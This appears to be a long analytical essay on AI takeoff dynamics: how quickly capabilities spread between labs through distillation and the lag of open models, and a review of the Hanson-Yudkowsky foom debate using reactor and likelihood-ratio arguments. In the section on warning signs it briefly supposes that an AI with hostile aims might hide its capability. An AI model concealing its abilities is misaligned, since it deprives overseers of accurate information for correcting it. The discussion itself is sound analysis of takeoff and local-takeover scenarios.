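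OpenAI revealed less when it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, because it hid the model's full reasoning from users. But rivals still learned that the approach worked, which made it a much safer investment. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, describes DeepSeek's R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model. R1 arrived four months after o1-preview, though it had not fully caught up. Open models had needed more than a year to match GPT-4. The dates alone don't show how DeepSeek built R1 so quickly.

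### Training on a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, collects the answers, and fine-tunes its own model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights or any knowledge of how its owner trained it. A change to one model's weights is useless in another, but distillation avoids this problem because the answers are ordinary text that another model can be trained on.

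In their paper on R1, DeepSeek's researchers compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, made by Alibaba. One copy, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, scored 47.0% on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Another, fine-tuned on answers from R1, scored 72.6%. For a model of that size, copying a stronger model's answers worked much better than repeating the kind of training that had produced R1.

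DeepSeek was using its own model as the teacher. Most leading companies forbid rivals from using their models this way. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they helped.

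Distillation also has limits. When the British and American governments' AI testing institutes evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3 on offensive cyber tasks, it beat China's GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That would make sense if the American companies' safeguards block most such requests, because competitors would then have few such answers to train on. A leader can also prevent distillation of its newest model by not releasing it to customers.

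### Finding the same thing twice

Keeping an improvement secret gives a developer less of an advantage if competitors are about to discover it independently. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced within a few days of each other that they each had a language model that reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Both models solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42. Neither company had published its method.

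On a smaller scale, separate teams released two self-modifying agents, SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, in April and May 2025. Both teams drew on earlier published work about agents that design other agents, so discoveries that seem independent often have a common origin. Publication can therefore speed up rivals even when nobody publishes the final step.

### How far behind are open models?

The most systematic estimates of the lag compare closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI found that open models trailed by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from January 2023 to October 2025. It estimates that they trailed by four months, or 8 points, from January to late May 2026.

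Epoch calculates a lag for each day and averages these over the whole period. For a given day, it takes the open model with the highest score so far and counts the days since the last date on which the best model in existence wasn't significantly better. To test for significance, Epoch recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. If the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, Epoch doesn't count the other model as significantly better.

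This rule favors the follower. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out five months before Kimi. On scores alone, Kimi was therefore about five months behind at release, and it fell further behind every day until a better open model replaced it. Epoch reports that the average lag would rise from four months to six if an open model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with. The 8-point difference also suggests a lag of about six months, since the best score has been rising by roughly 15 points a year.

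In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for cyber tasks only. It matched each open model with the closed model that performed most like it and compared their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

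AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It regards the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also warns that the result doesn't predict how soon open models will match two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, that made unusually large jumps in April 2026. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate for cyber tasks, from October 2026, of 6 to 7 months, which at least suggests that the narrowing hasn't continued.

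All these estimates measure the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched, but a leader's rivals need to know how long they will take to match its current best model. The two are the same if everyone advances steadily, but not if the leader has just jumped ahead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates the difference with another index. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. Nobody could know then how long open models would take to reach 60.

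### How often the lead changes hands

The leader's closest rivals are other large companies, so the lag of open models is only weak evidence of its lead over them. Epoch AI has also tracked which model had the highest ECI score since March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 other models took the top spot and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is well within the margin of error. Several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only significant differences. It also counts models rather than companies, so a company that replaces its own best model appears as a new leader. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 then led for 98, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. Globaia, which plots the same index, counts 12 changes from one company to another.

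Frequent changes in the lead show that the top companies are close together, but not that they are learning from one another. Suppose three companies improve at the same pace, share nothing, and each release a model every six months. If their releases are evenly spaced, the lead will change every two months. It would change about as often if each company copied everything the others did.

Percentage gaps between ECI scores are hard to interpret because the index has no natural zero. Six percent of a score of 160 is nearly 10 points, or almost eight months of progress at 15 points a year. Some people still take the close scores as a sign that no company can win outright. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, comments on a chart in which the top model's lead shrinks from 26% to 6%. If that is right, he writes, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market.

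### Models that nobody outside has seen

Every one of these measures uses release dates, and companies can use a model long before they release it. Model 2 at Anthropic, for example, finished training in July 2026, according to The Indian Express, and was still unreleased more than three months later. The effect on the lag is simple to work out:

true lag = public lag + time the leader holds its model back − time the follower holds its model back

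If the public lag is four months, but the leader holds its models back for three months and the follower for one, the true lag is six months. The true lag would be shorter than the public one if followers held their models back for longer than the leader, but they have less reason to, since many of them attract attention and customers by releasing strong open models. Epoch acknowledges that its estimate is probably too small, both because of unreleased models and because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, which their developers can practise on.

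Holding a model back also changes what the lag means, because its owner can use it for research while nobody else can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power on their AIs as members of the public do, and so get far more out of the same model. That number is offhand, but a large difference is very likely.

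### The arithmetic of a lead

Whether a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast everyone is moving. If capability doubles every D months and a follower is L months behind, the follower now has what the leader had L months ago. Since then, the leader has doubled its capability L/D times, so its advantage is:

leader's capability / follower's capability = 2^(L/D)

The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete has recently doubled about every four months. On that measure, a four-month lag means that the leader's agents can handle tasks twice as long. (A different measure of capability would have a different doubling time and give a different factor.) Now suppose progress becomes four times as fast, so that D falls to one month. What happens to the leader's advantage depends on what happens to the lag:

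| | Doubling time | Lag | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speedup | 4 months | 4 months | 2 times |
| After, if the lag shrinks in proportion | 1 month | 1 month | 2 times |
| After, if only half of the lag shrinks | 1 month | 2.5 months | 5.7 times |
| After, if the lag stays the same | 1 month | 4 months | 16 times |

In the second row, followers benefit from the speedup as much as the leader does, so the world changes very quickly without any company pulling ahead. Hanson had little objection to this kind of fast, distributed takeoff. In the last row, the leader is no further ahead in time, but its advantage grows from 2 to 16 because each month brings more progress. A company can therefore become dominant without lengthening its lead.

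The lag could also grow if the leader's AI speeds up its research and followers have nothing comparable. If the leader then doubles every month while followers still double every four months, the leader's advantage is 16-fold after four months, as in the last row, and 128-fold after eight. By then the lag has grown to seven months. Yudkowsky expected roughly this pattern.

### Will the lag shrink?

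Part of the lag depends on how quickly people or AIs can do research. A follower has to work out what the leader did, write the code, run experiments and correct mistakes. If AI speeds up this work everywhere, this part of the lag should shrink along with the doubling time. Other delays depend less on research speed. Training runs take weeks or months, data centres take longer to build, chip orders have waiting lists, and new staff have notice periods. Better AI may shorten some of these delays a little, but it won't shorten them fourfold by itself. I therefore find something like the third row of the table more plausible than either extreme.

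The evidence so far doesn't settle whether improvements are reaching competitors faster or slower. Epoch's estimate for open models rose from three months to four, while AISI's estimate for cyber tasks fell during a period of rapid progress. But Epoch's two figures cover very different lengths of time, and the one-month change is only half of what a stricter test would add.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the 1.9-fold acceleration in METR's assessment of Anthropic falls to 1.4-fold when METR includes models from other laboratories. This suggests that Anthropic has accelerated more than its rivals. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offers two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'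 models are. METR also lacked comparable access to the other companies' unreleased models, which would matter for this comparison.

### What helps a leader keep its lead

Companies can withhold their methods. Anthropic removed material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it says would help other developers. If that is right, its rivals have not yet discovered everything Anthropic knows.

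Experiments take up much of a developer's research computing, and a rival that already knew the results could skip many of them. The saving could be large, which gives leaders a strong reason to prevent leaks.

A developer that knows all of the leader's methods can still fall behind if its computing power grows more slowly. Computing power is harder to copy than knowledge, because any number of companies can use the same idea at once but only one can use a given chip at a time. Globaia puts the growth in computing power at about fivefold a year. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a leader whose supply of chips grows fivefold gets 15 times as much out of them each year, while a follower with a fixed supply gets three times as much.

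On the other hand, developers need much less computing power to reach a given level later on. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about a seventh as much computation as training GPT-5, though it labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out eight and a half months after GPT-5 and had almost the same ECI score, 149.7 compared with 150.0. A company short of chips can therefore still follow the leaders, though it will find it harder to become one.

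The shortage would matter more if AI did most of the research. Cotra's formula gives labour and experiments equal weight, so a rival with equally productive researchers but a tenth of the leader's computing power for experiments would make discoveries about 32% as fast. If the researchers were AIs running on chips, the rival would also have only a tenth of the labour, and would make discoveries 10% as fast.

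Location also seems to matter, though its effect is hard to separate from that of access to chips. Every model that has led the ECI since 2023 came from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

### What works against it

A leading AI company has to pay for its chips, usually by selling access to its models. But selling access lets rivals study the models and train on their answers. A company that keeps its best model to itself avoids this but gives up the revenue. It might accept that if a few months of exclusive use for research were worth more than the sales. Investors might also pay for the chips for a while.

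Followers also compete on price. AISI calculated that, on cyber tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. If customers accept a model a few months behind, the leader has less time to profit from each improvement, and so less money for the next one. Customers who need the best model will still pay more for it, which is presumably why the leaders' revenues have kept growing.

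### A handful of leaders

The present industry doesn't closely match what either Hanson or Yudkowsky pictured in 2008. No single project has left the rest behind, since the lead has passed back and forth between a few companies. But those companies share much less than Hanson expected, and rivals often learn from them against their wishes.

Hanson's list of factors helps explain the mixture. Information leaks, and common programming languages and similar model designs make it usable elsewhere. This keeps the leaders close together and followers within a few months of them. Unequal access to chips and money, which he also listed, keeps the leading group small. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list in 2008, so the existence of a small leading group doesn't by itself favour either of them.

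A small group could still become a single leader without any dramatic event. One crude test of whether it has outrun everyone else combined is to compare its capability with the sum of its rivals', assuming they could pool theirs perfectly. A leader twice as capable as each rival is level with two of them together and behind three, while a leader 16 times as capable is ahead of 15. The sum understates the leader's position, because ten weak researchers may never find what one strong researcher can. But a leader that is ahead in research may still depend on its rivals' customers, suppliers and governments for chips and electricity, which the test doesn't include.

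## Can results from limited systems tell us about an intelligence explosion?

Most of the self-improving systems in these experiments levelled off. Yudkowsky's 2008 posts contain an answer consistent with these results. If self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion only above some threshold, every system below the threshold will level off, even one just below it. Weak systems would therefore level off whether an explosion was near or was never going to happen.

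### Either side of the critical point

The argument borrows from nuclear physics the quantity k, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron produces. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Yudkowsky compares a k of 0.9994 with a k of 1.0006. If a pile starts with 1,000 neutrons and gets no more from outside, a k of 0.9994 leaves about 550 after 1,000 rounds and two or three after 10,000. Over the same intervals, a k of 1.0006 produces totals of about 1,820 and 400,000.

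The higher figure is for the Chicago pile, which Enrico Fermi's team built. Yudkowsky returned to the story in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Nate Soares. Its online supplement, *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, describes how the radioactivity rose about 16,000-fold in 28 minutes. If k had been another 0.65% higher, the pile would have exploded. Fermi stopped well short of that because he understood the reaction, and he had announced beforehand that the readings would keep climbing. Someone who knew only that smaller piles got slightly warm would have had no reason to expect the readings to do so.

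Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI researchers know far less about their systems than Fermi knew about his reactor. In an imaginary dialogue in the supplement, Simplicio argues that every self-reinforcing process runs into a limit, so stacking more bricks must be safe. Salviati replies that the limit needn't be low. He is right, and for the same reason, a plateau in one self-modifying agent with one base model is poor evidence about where a much stronger system would stop improving.

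One important difference, though, is that extra neutrons don't change the arrangement of uranium and graphite that determines a pile's k. A self-improving AI changes the system that makes the improvements, so its k can rise as it gets better or fall as the easy improvements run out. The pile shows that a small change can have enormous effects near a threshold, but it isn't evidence that AI has such a threshold or that present systems are near it.

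### What a plateau is worth as evidence

The threshold argument protects foom from the plateaus, but it also prevents anyone from counting the plateaus in foom's favour. The usual way to measure what an observation is worth is the likelihood ratio:

odds of A over B afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the observation if A is true / chance of it if B is true)

If both theories give a plateau the same chance, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. In practice, the ratio probably disfavors foom slightly. A weak system that kept accelerating would have been good evidence for a fast takeoff, so the failure of weak systems to do so must count slightly against one.

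The same method shows why speed and locality need separate evidence. The percentages below are illustrative rather than measured. Each row gives the chance of an observation under four views of takeoff. The last two columns show how likely someone should think "fast" and "local" are after that observation, if they started with 25% on each view and therefore 50% on each of "fast" and "local".

| Observation | Fast, local | Fast, distributed | Slow, local | Slow, distributed | Belief in fast | Belief in local |
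|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent with a frozen model levels off | 90% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 49% | 50% |
| One project's improvements soon work for its rivals | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 50% | 25% |
| Each new model speeds up its developer's research more than the last | 60% | 60% | 15% | 15% | 80% | 50% |

In the middle row, the observation is three times as likely under the distributed views, so belief in a local takeoff falls by half. Belief in a fast takeoff doesn't change, because the observation is equally likely at either speed. The bottom row has the opposite effect. The plateau in the top row barely changes anything, even though people argue about that result most often.

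Many people also think that fast takeoffs are usually local and slow ones usually distributed, which changes the calculation. Suppose someone starts with 40% on fast and local, 40% on slow and distributed, and 10% on each of the other two combinations. After the observation in the middle row, their probability of a fast takeoff falls from 50% to 35%. This drop comes entirely from the assumed link between speed and locality. Hanson doesn't assume that link, so he could accept the same evidence about sharing and still expect rapid growth.

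### Would anyone see the threshold coming?

A pile below the critical point multiplies a steady supply of neutrons from outside 10-fold at a k of 0.9 and 100-fold at 0.99, so physicists can track k as it rises towards 1. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the wartime atomic project, records that Fermi's team took measurements throughout construction to avoid reaching the critical size by accident.

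Smyth's account also shows that small tests can mislead. The pile went critical when only partly complete, which showed that the values of k from earlier experiments were too low. The team was safe because it had allowed for error and kept measuring as it built.

METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic corresponds to a k of about 0.5. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation of models adds 0.1 to k. The pace would settle at 2.5 times the old rate, then 3.3, 5 and 10, before k reached the threshold of 1 in the fifth generation, which would give plenty of warning. If a single generation instead raised k from 0.5 to 1.1, there would be no intermediate stages. The sudden gains in hardware or insight that Yudkowsky described are reasons to expect such a jump.

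The warnings also get harder to interpret as k rises. A loop reaches 90% of its final level within four rounds when k is 0.5, but takes 22 rounds when k is 0.9. An observer who sees progress still speeding up after five rounds may not be able to tell whether it will settle. Running the same self-improvement loop on each new base model, and checking whether the feedback gets stronger, would give a better warning. The STOP experiments, where one loop made GPT-3.5's programs worse and GPT-4's better, are a very small example.

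Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff than Yudkowsky does, argued in late 2021 that the warnings would be obvious, because AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. He accepted that AI would eventually produce runaway growth, and gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. But he expected the world economy to double in four years before it ever doubled in one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises their exchange and quotes both men.

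Yudkowsky replied that economic output might not reflect the early stages of an intelligence explosion. Regulators might keep useful AI out of the economy, and an AI with hostile aims might hide how capable it was. Progress that is smooth on one measure may also look sudden on the measure people care about. In the essay's example, an AI's effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor research paper, but after rising from 66 to 200 it transforms society.

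Regulation and slow adoption are stronger objections to watching GDP than to watching research inside AI companies, where they would hide little. Deception is a more general problem. An AI that concealed its ability would make k look too low, and the early uranium tests were wrong in the same dangerous direction.

They also argued about whether intelligence has a threshold. Yudkowsky's main evidence was the large gap between what chimpanzees and humans can do, despite their fairly similar brains. Christiano answered that evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unmade for a long time. AI companies constantly look for such improvements, so they should leave fewer of them unmade. Yudkowsky agreed that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers are aiming for general ability, but he didn't think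 this made a gradual path clearly the most likely. In 2008, he had called the human case only a light suggestion of a threshold.

METR's finding somewhat favours Christiano, because he predicted that AI would give research a moderate boost, whereas Yudkowsky's view only allows for it. The finding is weaker evidence about how long the boost will stay moderate.

### Hanson's later position

In *Foom Debate, Again*, which MIRI included in the 2013 book, Hanson granted that AIs able to redesign their own minds would be a new factor in the world, and that this could affect how well they improve themselves. But he argued that dozens of factors had come and gone over the past few million years, while growth had suddenly and lastingly jumped only three times. He concluded that one more factor was unlikely to cause foom unless there was a particular reason to think it was the right kind.

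Yudkowsky thought there was a reason, and had already complained that Hanson was extrapolating old trends with categories too coarse to describe the new feedback loop. Counting past factors seems a weak guide here, since the count depends on how finely one divides history. Still, Hanson's demand for a reason is fair, and measurements showing a feedback loop getting stronger would be a much better reason than a description of one.

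In 2014, responding to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Hanson questioned how one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could become better at innovation than everyone else put together. He argued that better software helps people write still better software, but that people outside the project benefit too, and that a project that cuts itself off to protect its discoveries gives up the revenue it needs to grow. He added that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices.

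Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a similar description of the scenario Hanson rejects, in which a single AI and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, then find one big innovation in architecture. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), says much the same picture was common a decade or two earlier, and adds that the AI would need very little computing power.

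Today's leading AI developers employ thousands of people, spend billions on chips, and sell their models around the world. As Christiano has pointed out, this counts against the idea that a small team in a basement would start an intelligence explosion. But Hanson's question of how a tiny project could out-innovate the rest of the world is less of an obstacle to a company that already has a large share of the world's AI chips and researchers.

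Hanson's view on speed has remained surprisingly close to Yudkowsky's. In a later post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he says that the world economy will probably enter a transition within the next few centuries. The transition would take about a decade, after which the economy would double every few months or faster, compared with every fifteen years now. This is a fast takeoff by most standards, though Hanson expects the whole economy to take part.

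Hanson has been much more doubtful about when it will start. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away and said that the AI boom of the time didn't look different from earlier ones. He also expected little of the progress to come in large lumps, since most innovation consists of many small steps. The comparison with earlier booms looks weak now that AI agents do a measurable share of AI research. His argument about lumps holds up better, because fast progress can still consist of many small steps.

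Hanson has also added requirements for a foom. In a passage quoted in *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, he says that the AI would have to manage enormous internal coordination problems and be a full agent with its own plans, not a mere tool. The agency requirement is easier to meet than it used to be. Coordination is still a reasonable worry for a system made of thousands of agents, though nobody knows whether it would be as hard for AIs as it is for large firms.

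Even so, Hanson did not dismiss the risk entirely, and he titled one post *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*. But in *Foom update*, Hanson (2022) observed that people have usually waited for concrete examples before working out how to control a new technology. Nobody in the year 1000 could have usefully planned for cars. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that waiting is safe only if the first example falls short of the threshold. This disagreement is about precautions and can persist even between people who agree on the probability of foom.

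### Scoring the two men

Both sides have cited language models as evidence for their views. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that events had fit his views better than Hanson's. In a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he argued that GPT-3 was simpler in design and more general than even he had expected, and that on Hanson's view nothing like it should exist. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay that scores their predictions, quotes this claim but could not find the specific argument he remembered making anywhere in the debate book.

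The essay compares how surprising later events would have been under each man's view, which is an informal likelihood ratio. The table below gives its verdicts. The last column, which isn't from the essay, shows the part of the foom dispute that each question mainly concerns.

| Question | Better prediction | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Would hand-coded knowledge, as in Cyc, work? | Yudkowsky | Neither |
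| Would AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky, slightly | Neither |
| Could AI systems share learned content? | Hanson | Locality |
| Would one project's improvements help others? | Hanson | Locality |
| Would algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson | Both |
| Would AI need human content? | Unclear | Both |
| Would a few insights or many small ones drive progress? | Depends on the reading | Both |

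The essay slightly favors Hanson. Its most telling example is computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. But the computing used in machine learning doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020. Needing huge amounts of hardware makes it harder for a small project to get far ahead unnoticed. It also slows any takeoff that has to wait for new chips, but matters much less if the chips are already in place.

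Commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* disputed several of its verdicts. The essay says that learned content moves easily between systems, partly because developers can sometimes average the weights of two models. One commenter objected that averaging works only for models that began training from the same point, which rules out most pairs of large language models. Another would have sided with Yudkowsky on that question, because developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch, but with Hanson on the question about human content. A third thought that Hanson's admiration for Cyc implied that deep learning shouldn't work at all.

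Another review of the essay drew the harsher lesson that if people still can't agree on who was right after the events, the original predictions may have been too vague to count as forecasts. That is too harsh for the question about computing power, where Yudkowsky made a specific prediction that was wrong. But it is about right for the question about insights, because the answer there depends on what counts as an insight.

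*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* instead examines Yudkowsky's wider record and argues that dramatic and apparently overconfident beliefs about technology have guided each stage of his career. Its stated purpose is to highlight the negative side of that record, so its examples aren't a balanced sample. A poor record is a reason to trust his intuitions less, but it has little bearing on an argument that others can check for themselves.

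None of the seven questions is about whether self-improvement becomes a runaway process once an AI is capable enough. One commenter suggested postponing judgement on most of them because neither man thinks the decisive period has begun. Waiting is sensible for the capability threshold, but some of the questions about locality don't need to wait. Researchers can now test whether improvements work in other people's systems, and the answer already matters to the companies involved.

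### Whose "self" is improving?

The word "self" fits most of these systems badly. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and Anthropic's loop, no single thing improves itself. The first split its work between two companies' models, and the second runs through staff, agents, computers and a series of separately trained models.

Yudkowsky wanted to reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that rewrites its own source code. By that standard, almost nothing in this field qualifies yet. If we apply his definition consistently, we can't count a plateau in the Darwin Gödel Machine as evidence against him or faster progress at Anthropic as evidence for him.

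Under a looser definition, the value of k depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Suppose each improvement leads to 0.3 further improvements through an AI's own edits, another 0.3 through the staff of the company that owns it, and another 0.5 through suppliers, customers and rivals. An experiment on the AI alone would correctly show a k of 0.3 and a plateau. The company, including its AI, would have a k of 0.6 and also level off. The industry as a whole would have a k of 1.1 and keep accelerating, even though no AI could sustain that acceleration by itself. This is close to what Hanson expected.

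A local takeoff is also possible with the same numbers. If the company's AIs learned to do most of what outsiders now contribute, its own k would rise from 0.6 towards 1.1, and it could keep growing after cutting itself off from them. Whether a takeoff is local then depends on how much of the loop one owner can carry out alone, which an experiment on a single agent can't measure.

The boundary also affects speed, because the outside parts of the loop are slow. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that a cascade of self-improvement can't move quickly through human brains, since nobody can modify them. Staff need time to read results, and factories need time to make chips. A loop that includes them could pass the threshold and still take years to double its output. If AIs took over the slow steps, the same k would produce much faster growth, so measuring the strength of the feedback today would not, by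 itself, predict the pace of a later takeoff.
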